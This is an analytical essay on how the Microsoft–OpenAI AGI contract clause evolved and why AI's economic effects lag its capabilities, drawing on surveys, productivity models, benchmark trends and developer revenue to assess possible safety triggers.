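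During this dispute, OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent would have been weak evidence of AGI under the 2019 definition, because programming is only one occupation. OpenAI could have argued that a good enough programmer can write software to do many other jobs, but someone would still have had to test that software on those jobs. The agent might have done better under the profit test, since companies spend a lot on programming. OpenAI never made the declaration, and the idea may have been useful mainly as a threat.

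The two chief executives also disagreed about how close AGI was. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly believed his company was on the verge of being able to declare it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in February 2025 that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His own benchmark, economic growth of 10% a year, would have preserved Microsoft's rights for much longer. Both men may have been sincere, but each held the view that suited his company, so neither could expect the other to accept his judgement.

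### The expert panel

The companies settled the dispute on October 28, 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring and received a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion.

The new agreement also reduced what Microsoft could lose. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and would cover models made after AGI. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would still lose its share of revenue, though OpenAI would spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft would also lose its exclusive rights and its position as the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

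These changes probably did as much as the panel to make the clause workable, because each side now has less to lose from a wrong answer and so less reason to fight over it.

It is hard to judge how well the panel would have worked. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that neither company had said how they would choose the panel's members, and that OpenAI declined to provide details. The announcement also contained no definition for the panel to apply. The restructuring also made the old profit test hard to interpret, because it replaced the investors' capped returns with ordinary shares, which have no maximum profit.

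The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. It could reject a premature claim, but it had no published power to investigate a system that OpenAI chose not to declare as AGI. This was reasonable in a contract where Microsoft mainly feared an early declaration. It would be a serious gap in a safety trigger, because the public also needs protection from late declarations.

The same agreement also included a limit that was easier to check. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would have to stay within limits on computing power. Computing power is a poor measure of intelligence or value, but an engineer can calculate it from records of the hardware and the length of the training run.

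### Amazon's redacted milestone

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Amazon's filings with the US securities regulator, which the technology news site GeekWire examined, Amazon was to pay $15 billion by the end of March and could invest the other $35 billion whenever it chose. It would have to invest the $35 billion if OpenAI moved to list its shares on the stock market, or within five business days of a "Mandatory Funding Event". Amazon redacted the definition of that event.

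The Verge and others speculated that the redacted event was the arrival of AGI. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire takes as a sign that the event was something else. His statement makes AGI a less likely candidate but doesn't rule it out, because the event would start a payment rather than end the deal.

People outside the companies can't tell from the public filing whether the event was AGI or something else, such as a revenue target. If it was AGI, OpenAI would have had a new reason to declare it early, since a declaration could bring in $35 billion within a week. Otherwise, the deal has little to do with AGI. Companies often keep commercial terms secret, but if a regulator kept the terms of a safety trigger secret, outsiders couldn't check it.

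On the day of the Amazon deal, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement saying that nothing in the deal changed their own agreement. In a line Willison quotes, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. They didn't say what the definition was.

### The end of the link and the "AGI era"

Two months later, on April 27, the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage would stay the same, but the total would be capped, at $38 billion according to Mint, which cites The Information. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

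The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Indian Express reports that the new agreement omitted it. The contract's 2019 definition became public only the following month, so outsiders first read it after it had stopped affecting payments.

The new terms replaced a judgement about technology with dates and a sum of money, which are much easier to verify. But the companies might have dropped even a well-defined AGI clause for other reasons. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud companies, and a fixed limit on its payments would make its finances easier to explain to investors before a stock market listing.

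The first prominent claim that OpenAI had reached AGI came four months later, when reaching AGI no longer affected the payments. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the September 3 press briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

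Reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" instead, according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that Brockman gave no particular definition, test or standard of evidence.

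Brockman had been less confident at the Musk trial that spring. *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the models were capable but "not fully connected to the world", and that society was still working out how to integrate them. This suggests that he then counted some real-world use as part of AGI. Astra is a newer and more capable model, so he had grounds to change his mind, but without a stated test nobody can tell whether the model had improved enough or his standard had changed.

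That same week, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best and said he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Siegler thinks Brockman was using the term as marketing.

Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that Brockman's remark came only 129 days after the amended contract, and describes a shift from a testable claim to an untestable one. Its criticism of Brockman's vagueness is fair, but the order of events doesn't suggest that OpenAI changed the contract to profit from the claim. Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration in September would have ended the revenue share. OpenAI had already given up that option in exchange for a cap on its payments and more freedom to choose its partners.

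### What the clause can teach about safety triggers

The AGI clause divided commercial rights between Microsoft and OpenAI. When OpenAI announced the October 2025 terms, it said Microsoft's rights would extend to models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement didn't define those guardrails, name anyone to check them, or require anyone to pause development, which makes the provision too vague to work as a safety trigger. The clause was never triggered, so its history provides no evidence about whether an economic trigger would give enough warning of a danger.

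The contract does provide evidence that AGI is hard to verify. Microsoft and OpenAI had expensive lawyers, far better access to the technology than any outsider, and a strong reason to agree on a test. They still ended up with a panel applying a secret definition, and then with no test. A government that wrote the Charter's definition into law would face the same difficulty, probably with less access. It also could not switch to a fixed date, as the companies did. A fixed date works for ending a payment, but a dangerous ability may arrive well before or after any date a regulator picks.

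A safety trigger would reverse some of the contract's incentives. OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI under the contract, but if the same finding obliged it to delay a release, it would have a reason to deny that AGI had arrived. Microsoft, as a large shareholder, might well agree. Under the contract, each company had billions of dollars at stake and a reason to challenge the other's claims. Under a safety trigger, the public would be most at risk from a late declaration but couldn't inspect the system. They would need a judge with access to unreleased models and the power to investigate without waiting for the developer to declare anything.

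## Why adoption and productivity follow capability, and by how long

A government that did not want to judge whether a system is AGI could wait until AI's effects appeared in economic statistics, but it would then act late, because economic impact lags behind capability. Electric motors took about forty years to supply half of the power in American factories. The lag for AI is probably much shorter, but nobody has measured it from start to finish, and it depends on which economic measure a trigger uses.

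### From a capable model to an economic statistic

Suppose a new model matches an experienced claims handler at reading an insurance claim, comparing it with the policy and deciding what to pay. Before anyone can use it at work, a software company has to build a product around it. The product needs access to the insurer's records, a limit on how much it can pay out and a log that an auditor can read. A more capable model might help write this software, but someone would still have to give it permission to see customers' medical files.

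The insurer then has to decide to buy the product. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 finance executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) and found that more than 40% of the executives' firms had not invested in AI in 2025. Of the executives at those firms, 42% thought the technology was too immature, 36% said their workforce wasn't trained to use it and 36% were concerned about privacy.

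Employees often start using chatbots without waiting for their employer to encourage it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. Where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, about 41% of workers had used one for work, and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained people to use it, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. An adoption figure can therefore be close to 100% while most people still do most of their work without a chatbot.

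Using the product doesn't by itself change how the insurer works. If a claims handler still opens every file, reads the AI's decision and signs it, the insurer saves only the difference in time between deciding a claim and checking the AI's decision. To save more, managers have to let the system settle small claims alone, move handlers to disputed claims and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

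Even then, output may not rise. An insurer that handles claims faster doesn't receive more of them, so it has to sell more policies, employ fewer people or find something else for its staff to do. Among the Danish chatbot users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other tasks in their job. Those tasks may be valuable, but they won't necessarily bring in more money that year.

Statistical offices add a further delay. In their March 2026 paper, Humlum and Vestergaard used pay records that ended in December 2024, and the company accounts available to them ended in 2022. Small effects are also hard to detect. US productivity growth can change by a percentage point or more from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, so economists might need several years of data to identify a gain of a few tenths of a point.

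These steps overlap, and a delay at one can hide rapid progress at another. Sarma and colleagues treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages. They say forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they have different stages in mind.

### Electric motors in factories

The best-known historical comparison comes from the economic historian Paul David. A practical electric lamp existed by 1879, and the first central power stations opened soon after, but only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899 (David 1990). Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats*, Buteau's summary of David's work. David wrote that an observer in 1900 might have said that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics!" He was adapting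 the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark about computers.

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because their owners had built them for steam power. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but did not change how the work was organized. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

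All this required a new factory, and owners whose old factories still worked had little reason to scrap them. Productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, once around half of factory power was electric.

An insurer whose handlers check every AI decision resembles a factory with an electric motor attached to its old shafts, because in both cases most of the gain depends on reorganising the work. But the forty-year delay is a poor guide to AI, because much of it came from buildings and machines that took decades to wear out. A firm can subscribe to an AI system in an afternoon and use it on computers it already owns. Humlum and Vestergaard cite evidence that workers have taken up generative AI faster than any earlier technology.

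### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can also fall before it rises. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained this in 2021 with a model they call the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph. Firms that adopt a major new technology have to invest in things such as new procedures, reorganised data and trained staff, which accountants mostly don't record as investments.

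Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. It moves ten of them to preparing its records for an AI system, so output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10%. If the prepared records are worth ten units to the firm, it has produced as much as before, but the statistics leave out the records. The next year the ten workers return to their usual work, and all 100 workers produce 115 units using the AI system. Measured productivity is now 15% above its original level, which overstates the improvement because some of the extra output is a return on the uncounted records.

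Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* applies the same reasoning to chatbots, whose users have to spend time learning before they produce more. The Danish survey contains some evidence of this investment. Of the new tasks workers attributed to AI, about 26% involved integrating it into the workplace and 35% involved checking its output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Accounting rules probably lead firms to understate their investment. Baslandze and colleagues found that small firms expected to put 64% of their AI spending in 2026 into operating costs such as subscriptions and training, which accountants usually treat as expenses.

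But extra work isn't always an investment. About 10% of Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot said that AI had given them new work, largely monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. That work may never raise output. While productivity is down, the statistics look much the same whether a firm is building something valuable or wasting its money, so the J-curve can explain disappointing figures but can't show that they will improve. The J-curve also means that productivity could move further from a trigger's threshold just as firms were adopting AI fastest.

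### When human work limits growth

David's account and the J-curve both describe delays that eventually end. Other economists argue that growth could remain modest for decades even if firms adopted AI promptly, because the tasks AI can't do would limit total output. If AI could process every insurance claim in a second but a person still had to inspect each damaged house, the number of inspectors would limit how many claims the insurer could settle.

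Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones put this idea into a growth model in which machines gradually take over tasks. In their model, the tasks left to humans could constrain growth, but growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the remaining tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and try to estimate how much they matter.

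Their result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine. If σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of some tasks produces only a finite amount of output. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at work that accounts for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. GDP is then multiplied by

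(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work that earns half of all labour income, or about a third of GDP. The formula gives these increases in GDP:

| Work that AI does with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

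Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, at which an AI that could do infinite software work would raise GDP by less than 1%. Yet the same AI could be very dangerous. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may speed up the risks while delaying the gains, since a criminal could use a superhuman programmer to hack the financial system.

The formula probably understates the eventual gain because it holds the amount of other work constant. If AI took over all cognitive work, many of the people who did it would move into the jobs that limit output, such as inspecting houses. Retraining them would take years, so the formula may be a reasonable guide to the short run.

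Jones and Tonetti simulate growth in a draft whose numbers they call preliminary. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. A trigger set at Nadella's benchmark of 10% growth would therefore fire around 2040 in the fast simulation and not before 2075 in the slow one.

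The historical estimates behind these simulations are fragile. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true amount of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

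Critics object more to the assumptions about the future. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes production bottlenecks. The main question is how long some tasks will still need people. In the simulations, growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last of these tasks. If AI and robots could do everything within a decade, the weak links would delay explosive growth only until firms had adopted the technology.

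### Acemoglu's arithmetic

For the next ten years, a simpler calculation may be more useful. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the effect of AI on productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving in cost on those tasks. His figures are about 4.6% and 14%:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The 2024 version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs, including machines as well as labour) by at most 0.66% over ten years. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, too little for any statistical office to distinguish from noise.

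Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. He began with a 27% saving in labour costs, the average from two early experiments with chatbots. That equals a saving of about 14% in total costs, because labour is only part of what a task costs.

The exposed share has probably risen most since then. Acemoglu's figure relied on judgements about 2023 language models, before AI agents could work on a task for hours. The sharp rise in GDPval scores since autumn 2025 also suggests an increase. The 23% has probably risen too, because it came from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to pay for a custom system. One general-purpose model can now do many kinds of office work.

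It is less clear whether the average saving has changed. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported average time savings of only 3% in an earlier version of their Danish study. This suggests that large savings in experiments can amount to small ones over a whole working week, although the figure isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's 27%, which applies only to the tasks that AI affects.

The next table shows how much the answer changes if the factors are larger. The first row contains Acemoglu's values, and the others are illustrations.

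| Tasks exposed to AI | Share of those worth doing with AI | Saving in total cost | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 50% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 50% | 28.8% | 5.8% |

Even the last row adds less than 0.6% a year. Other economists have reached similar figures with much the same method. Aghion and Simon Bunel replaced some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate, according to Jones and Tonetti. Baslandze and colleagues report that Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points. The same method can produce all of these figures, so most of the disagreement must be about the inputs.

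*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu's method excludes the most important channels, especially faster research, and that greater use of computing in research could double productivity growth. That is a strong objection to using 0.66% as a forecast for the whole economy. The method also works best for small changes, so it can't rule out a transformation in which AI takes over most tasks. It seems sound for estimating how much making existing work cheaper would add to productivity by the early 2030s, provided the inputs are up to date.

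### Capability and use since 2023

METR measures a system's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. At a 50% success rate, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time from Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute are closer to four months.

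METR's tests no longer measure the strongest models well. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. In March, it had corrected a modelling error, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, doesn't depend on the length of tasks. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, at 167. The best score has risen by around 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The points have no natural meaning, so the index can show that progress has sped up but not how much more work a system can do.

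Surveys of use are even harder to compare. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues note in *Firm Data on AI* (2026) that estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten across recent studies. In their own survey, 78% of US firms said in November 2025 that they used AI, while the US Census Bureau's figure for the following month was 18%. They gave senior executives a list of technologies that included robotics and machine learning for data processing, and counted a firm as using AI if it used any of them. A law that tightened safeguards once half of all firms used AI would have taken effect by late 2025 if it relied on their survey, but not if it relied on the Census Bureau's.

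The Census figure had been 5% in February 2024. Part of the rise to 18% came from a change in the survey, when the bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months under the new question.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

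| Measure | Earliest figure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 50% success (METR) | 3.5 minutes (March 2023) | 214 minutes (August) | At least 16 hours (May) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (March 2023) | 150 (August) | 167 (September) |
| US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 5% (February 2024) | 18% (December, new question) | 22% (eight months later) |
| Large firms expanding use of agents (McKinsey) | – | 27% | 40% (August) |

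McKinsey's two results are useful to compare because they come from the same survey. Use of agents by large firms rose by about half in a year, but the share of firms that saw an effect on profit did not increase. Comparing the table's growth in capability (hundreds of times over) with its growth in use (about fourfold) means little, since a time horizon has no upper limit and the share of firms using AI can't exceed 100%.

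The benchmarks may also overstate how much of this capability firms can use. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score, and its 50% time horizon is the task length at which half of attempts fail. An insurer would want a success rate closer to 99% before letting a system pay claims alone. If a system fails at a constant rate per hour of work, a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% success shrinks to about 14 minutes at 99%. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) therefore treats such benchmarks as leading indicators, not direct estimates of economic productivity.

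### Danish workers

Humlum and Vestergaard's study is among the most careful on pay and hours. For a late 2024 survey with Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations that AI could easily affect, including accountants, programmers, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces replied, and Humlum and Vestergaard linked their answers to monthly government records of each person's pay, hours and occupation.

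Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours changed after November 2022 for chatbot users and comparable non-users. They found no difference between the groups, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said that AI saved them more than an hour a day. They compared changes in pay because users earned more than non-users, by about 9% where their employers encouraged chatbots, and this difference had existed before ChatGPT.

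A limit of 2% is tight for a study of this kind, but it doesn't rule out the effects that other surveys suggest. If AI saves an average worker 3% of her time and her employer passes on a small part of that in pay, her pay rises by a fraction of 1%, which the study couldn't detect. The data also end in December 2024, before most firms had access to agents that could carry out long tasks. The study therefore shows that two years of widespread chatbot use had little effect on pay and hours in Denmark, but it can't show the effects of the systems in use in 2026.

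By December 2024, however, chatbot users had become more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation. They may have moved before they started using chatbots, since people new to a job have more reason to ask for help. If AI did help people to change jobs, a trigger based on average pay or total employment would miss that effect.

### Executives' estimates

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, executives reported a gain of 0.29% over that period, or about 0.1% a year, and expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

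These averages are rough because executives chose between broad categories, such as an increase of less than 5%, which Yotzov and colleagues counted as 2.5%. The executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, so some may not have noticed what their staff were doing with it. But they have forecast their own firms' sales and employment fairly well in the past, so their expectation of a larger gain is worth taking seriously.

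Baslandze and colleagues come closest to measuring a lag directly. They asked finance executives how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8%. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and the productivity gain calculated from those answers was only 0.6%. For 2026, the executives expected 3.0% on the first measure and 1.8% on the second. The gain they perceived in 2025 thus equals the revenue-based gain they expected a year later, and the two figures were also close within each of four broad sectors.

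One explanation is that revenue follows a real improvement in productivity by about a year. That would fit the insurer, which settles claims faster but needs time to win new customers. However, the match relies on a forecast for 2026 that may prove too optimistic. The executives may also have overestimated the gain in 2025. METR found such a mistake in an experiment with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them faster. Actual revenue figures for 2026 would help show which explanation is right.

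### Code and finished software

Programming should have one of the shortest lags, because programmers adopted AI early and can deliver their work over the internet. Yet according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

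Weak links could explain a gap of this size. Suppose that writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and that AI lets programmers do it 2.8 times as fast while design, testing and review take as long as before. The total time falls to

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so the same team can release about 30% more software. The 36% is an assumption chosen to fit the result, and more coding activity doesn't always mean faster coding. But the example shows how a very large gain in one task can become a modest gain in finished products, even when nobody is slow to adopt the technology.

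The missing downloads suggest that demand is another limit. People have limited time to try new programs, and much of the extra software may be of little use to anyone. A trigger based on lines of code would have fired long before one based on the number of customers.

### Young workers

The strongest evidence of an effect on employment concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers. They estimated in 2025 that generative AI had reduced employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI by 16% relative to others. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19%, though they found no widespread displacement of workers.

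They allowed for shocks that affect a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales. This weakens the explanation that struggling technology firms hired fewer people of every kind. But higher interest rates or a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could still have affected junior programmers more than senior ones at the same firm.

Humlum and Vestergaard could test the link to AI more directly because they knew which Danish workplaces encouraged chatbot use. They found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. If chatbots were replacing young workers, the decline should have been larger where employers encouraged chatbot use.

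This counts against AI as the main cause in Denmark up to the end of 2024. The American update covers a longer period and more capable systems, so both results could be correct. Employers might also have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work later. In that case, the decline would appear even at firms that hadn't yet adopted AI. An economic measure can react early to expectations, as share prices do, but nobody could tell from the figure alone whether employers had judged the technology correctly.

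### How long the lag is

The evidence suggests that the length of the lag depends on what is measured. Many workers began using chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release, with or without their employers' help. About three years after the release, most firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used some form of AI, but their executives reported an average productivity gain of 0.29%. Revenue may rise about a year after firms perceive productivity gains. In Denmark, effects on average pay and hours were too small to detect after two years.

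Nobody can yet say how long national productivity lags behind AI capability. US productivity growth picked up in 2024 and 2025, and some economists credit AI with part of the increase, but Baslandze and colleagues regard its role as unclear. Other changes in the economy could also explain the increase, and nobody can observe how US productivity would have grown without AI.

The lag also differs between sectors. British firms in information and communications reported an average productivity gain of 0.8% over three years, nearly three times the average for all firms in the four-country survey. A trigger could respond somewhat earlier if it used figures from the fastest sectors, although a few large companies can influence a single sector more easily.

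Lags measured so far may also be a poor guide to later ones. Most of the studies describe chatbots that needed a person to ask each question and use each answer. If agents learn to connect themselves to a firm's records, write its new procedures and check one another's work, several steps between capability and output will shorten at once. Steps that depend on law, trust or physical equipment may take as long as before. A hospital, for instance, would still need a regulator's approval before an AI system could prescribe drugs.

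For a safety trigger, a lag of a year or two matters more when capability is growing quickly. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, then after a lag of *L* months the newest systems can complete tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as the systems whose effects the economic figures are showing:

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
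| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times |

The largest figures deserve little confidence because they assume that a recent trend continues well beyond the range that METR can measure. The first row is more reliable. With a lag of one year and a doubling time of four months, by the time a regulator saw the effects of systems that could do an hour's work, they would already be dealing with systems that could do a full day's work.

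## How pricing, accounting and release decisions change revenue and profit

Firms' productivity gains from AI have been small so far, but AI developers' revenue has grown fast. Anthropic's annual revenue rose more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025. Firms pay for a system before they know how much it will raise their output, so a trigger based on developers' revenue could fire well before one based on productivity. But revenue can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to capability, because it depends on prices, chip supply, accounting methods and which models a developer decides to sell.

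### Revenue since 2023

Most published figures are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. OpenAI's figures for 2023 to 2025 come from its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and Anthropic's come from its own announcements and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the figures for summer 2026 and attributes them to the companies, though Reuters had credited Anthropic's to an unnamed source.

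Booked revenue is what a company's accountants record for a period that has ended. Anthropic's booked revenue became public on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. The table's annual figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and its nine-month figure comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing, but not of the part-year accounts.

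| Date | OpenAI's run rate | Anthropic's run rate | Revenue that Anthropic booked in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion (company) | $0.1 billion (company) | $0.04 billion (annual accounts) |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion (company) | $1 billion (company) | $0.39 billion (annual accounts) |
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion (company) | $9 billion (company) | $4.59 billion (annual accounts) |
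| Summer 2026 | Over $40 billion (company) | Over $65 billion (company) | $33.24 billion by September 30 (part-year accounts) |
| Late September 2026 | About $70 billion (unnamed sources) | – | – |

OpenAI's last figure is the least certain. It comes from a later Axios report and is about three quarters higher than the figure reported six weeks earlier, so the two may not measure the same thing. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) also describes OpenAI's revenue as accelerating. But OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and hasn't published accounts that could confirm the figure.

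The table suggests that revenue is a poor measure of capability. At the end of 2024 OpenAI's revenue run rate was six times Anthropic's, but by summer 2026 Anthropic's was higher. Both companies' models were near the frontier throughout, and no benchmark showed a gap or reversal that large.

Revenue growth can also slow while models keep improving. Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by $5.4 billion between the second and third. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that this was the first time revenue had grown by fewer dollars than in the previous quarter. Yet Anthropic released two improved models in September, the last month of the third quarter.

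Revenue reflects growth in spending by existing customers, which surveys of adoption miss. By September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A survey of whether firms use AI would have counted each of them once in both years.

### Why revenue can understate capability

Revenue is price multiplied by use, and the price of a given level of AI performance falls quickly. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of several benchmarks, and found that the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech estimated a slower decline, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Even at a fivefold decline, customers could do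 five times as much of the same work a year later without spending more.

Developers' revenue has grown anyway because customers do far more work with AI and pay extra for newer models. But a better model can cost less to use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency. If every Opus 5 customer switched and did the same amount of work, Anthropic's revenue from them would fall by about 40%, even though they would be using a more capable model.

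Free use adds little or nothing to revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at most $640 million on free access to Claude in the first half of 2026, about 7% of its spending on computing. The benefit to users can be much larger than the cost. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked Americans how much someone would have to pay them to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, or about $97 billion a year for 82 million users. People may overstate such amounts in surveys, but even a tenth of that total would exceed OpenAI's worldwide revenue run rate at the end of 2024. GDP also leaves out most of this benefit because it counts what people pay for a service, not what it is worth to them.

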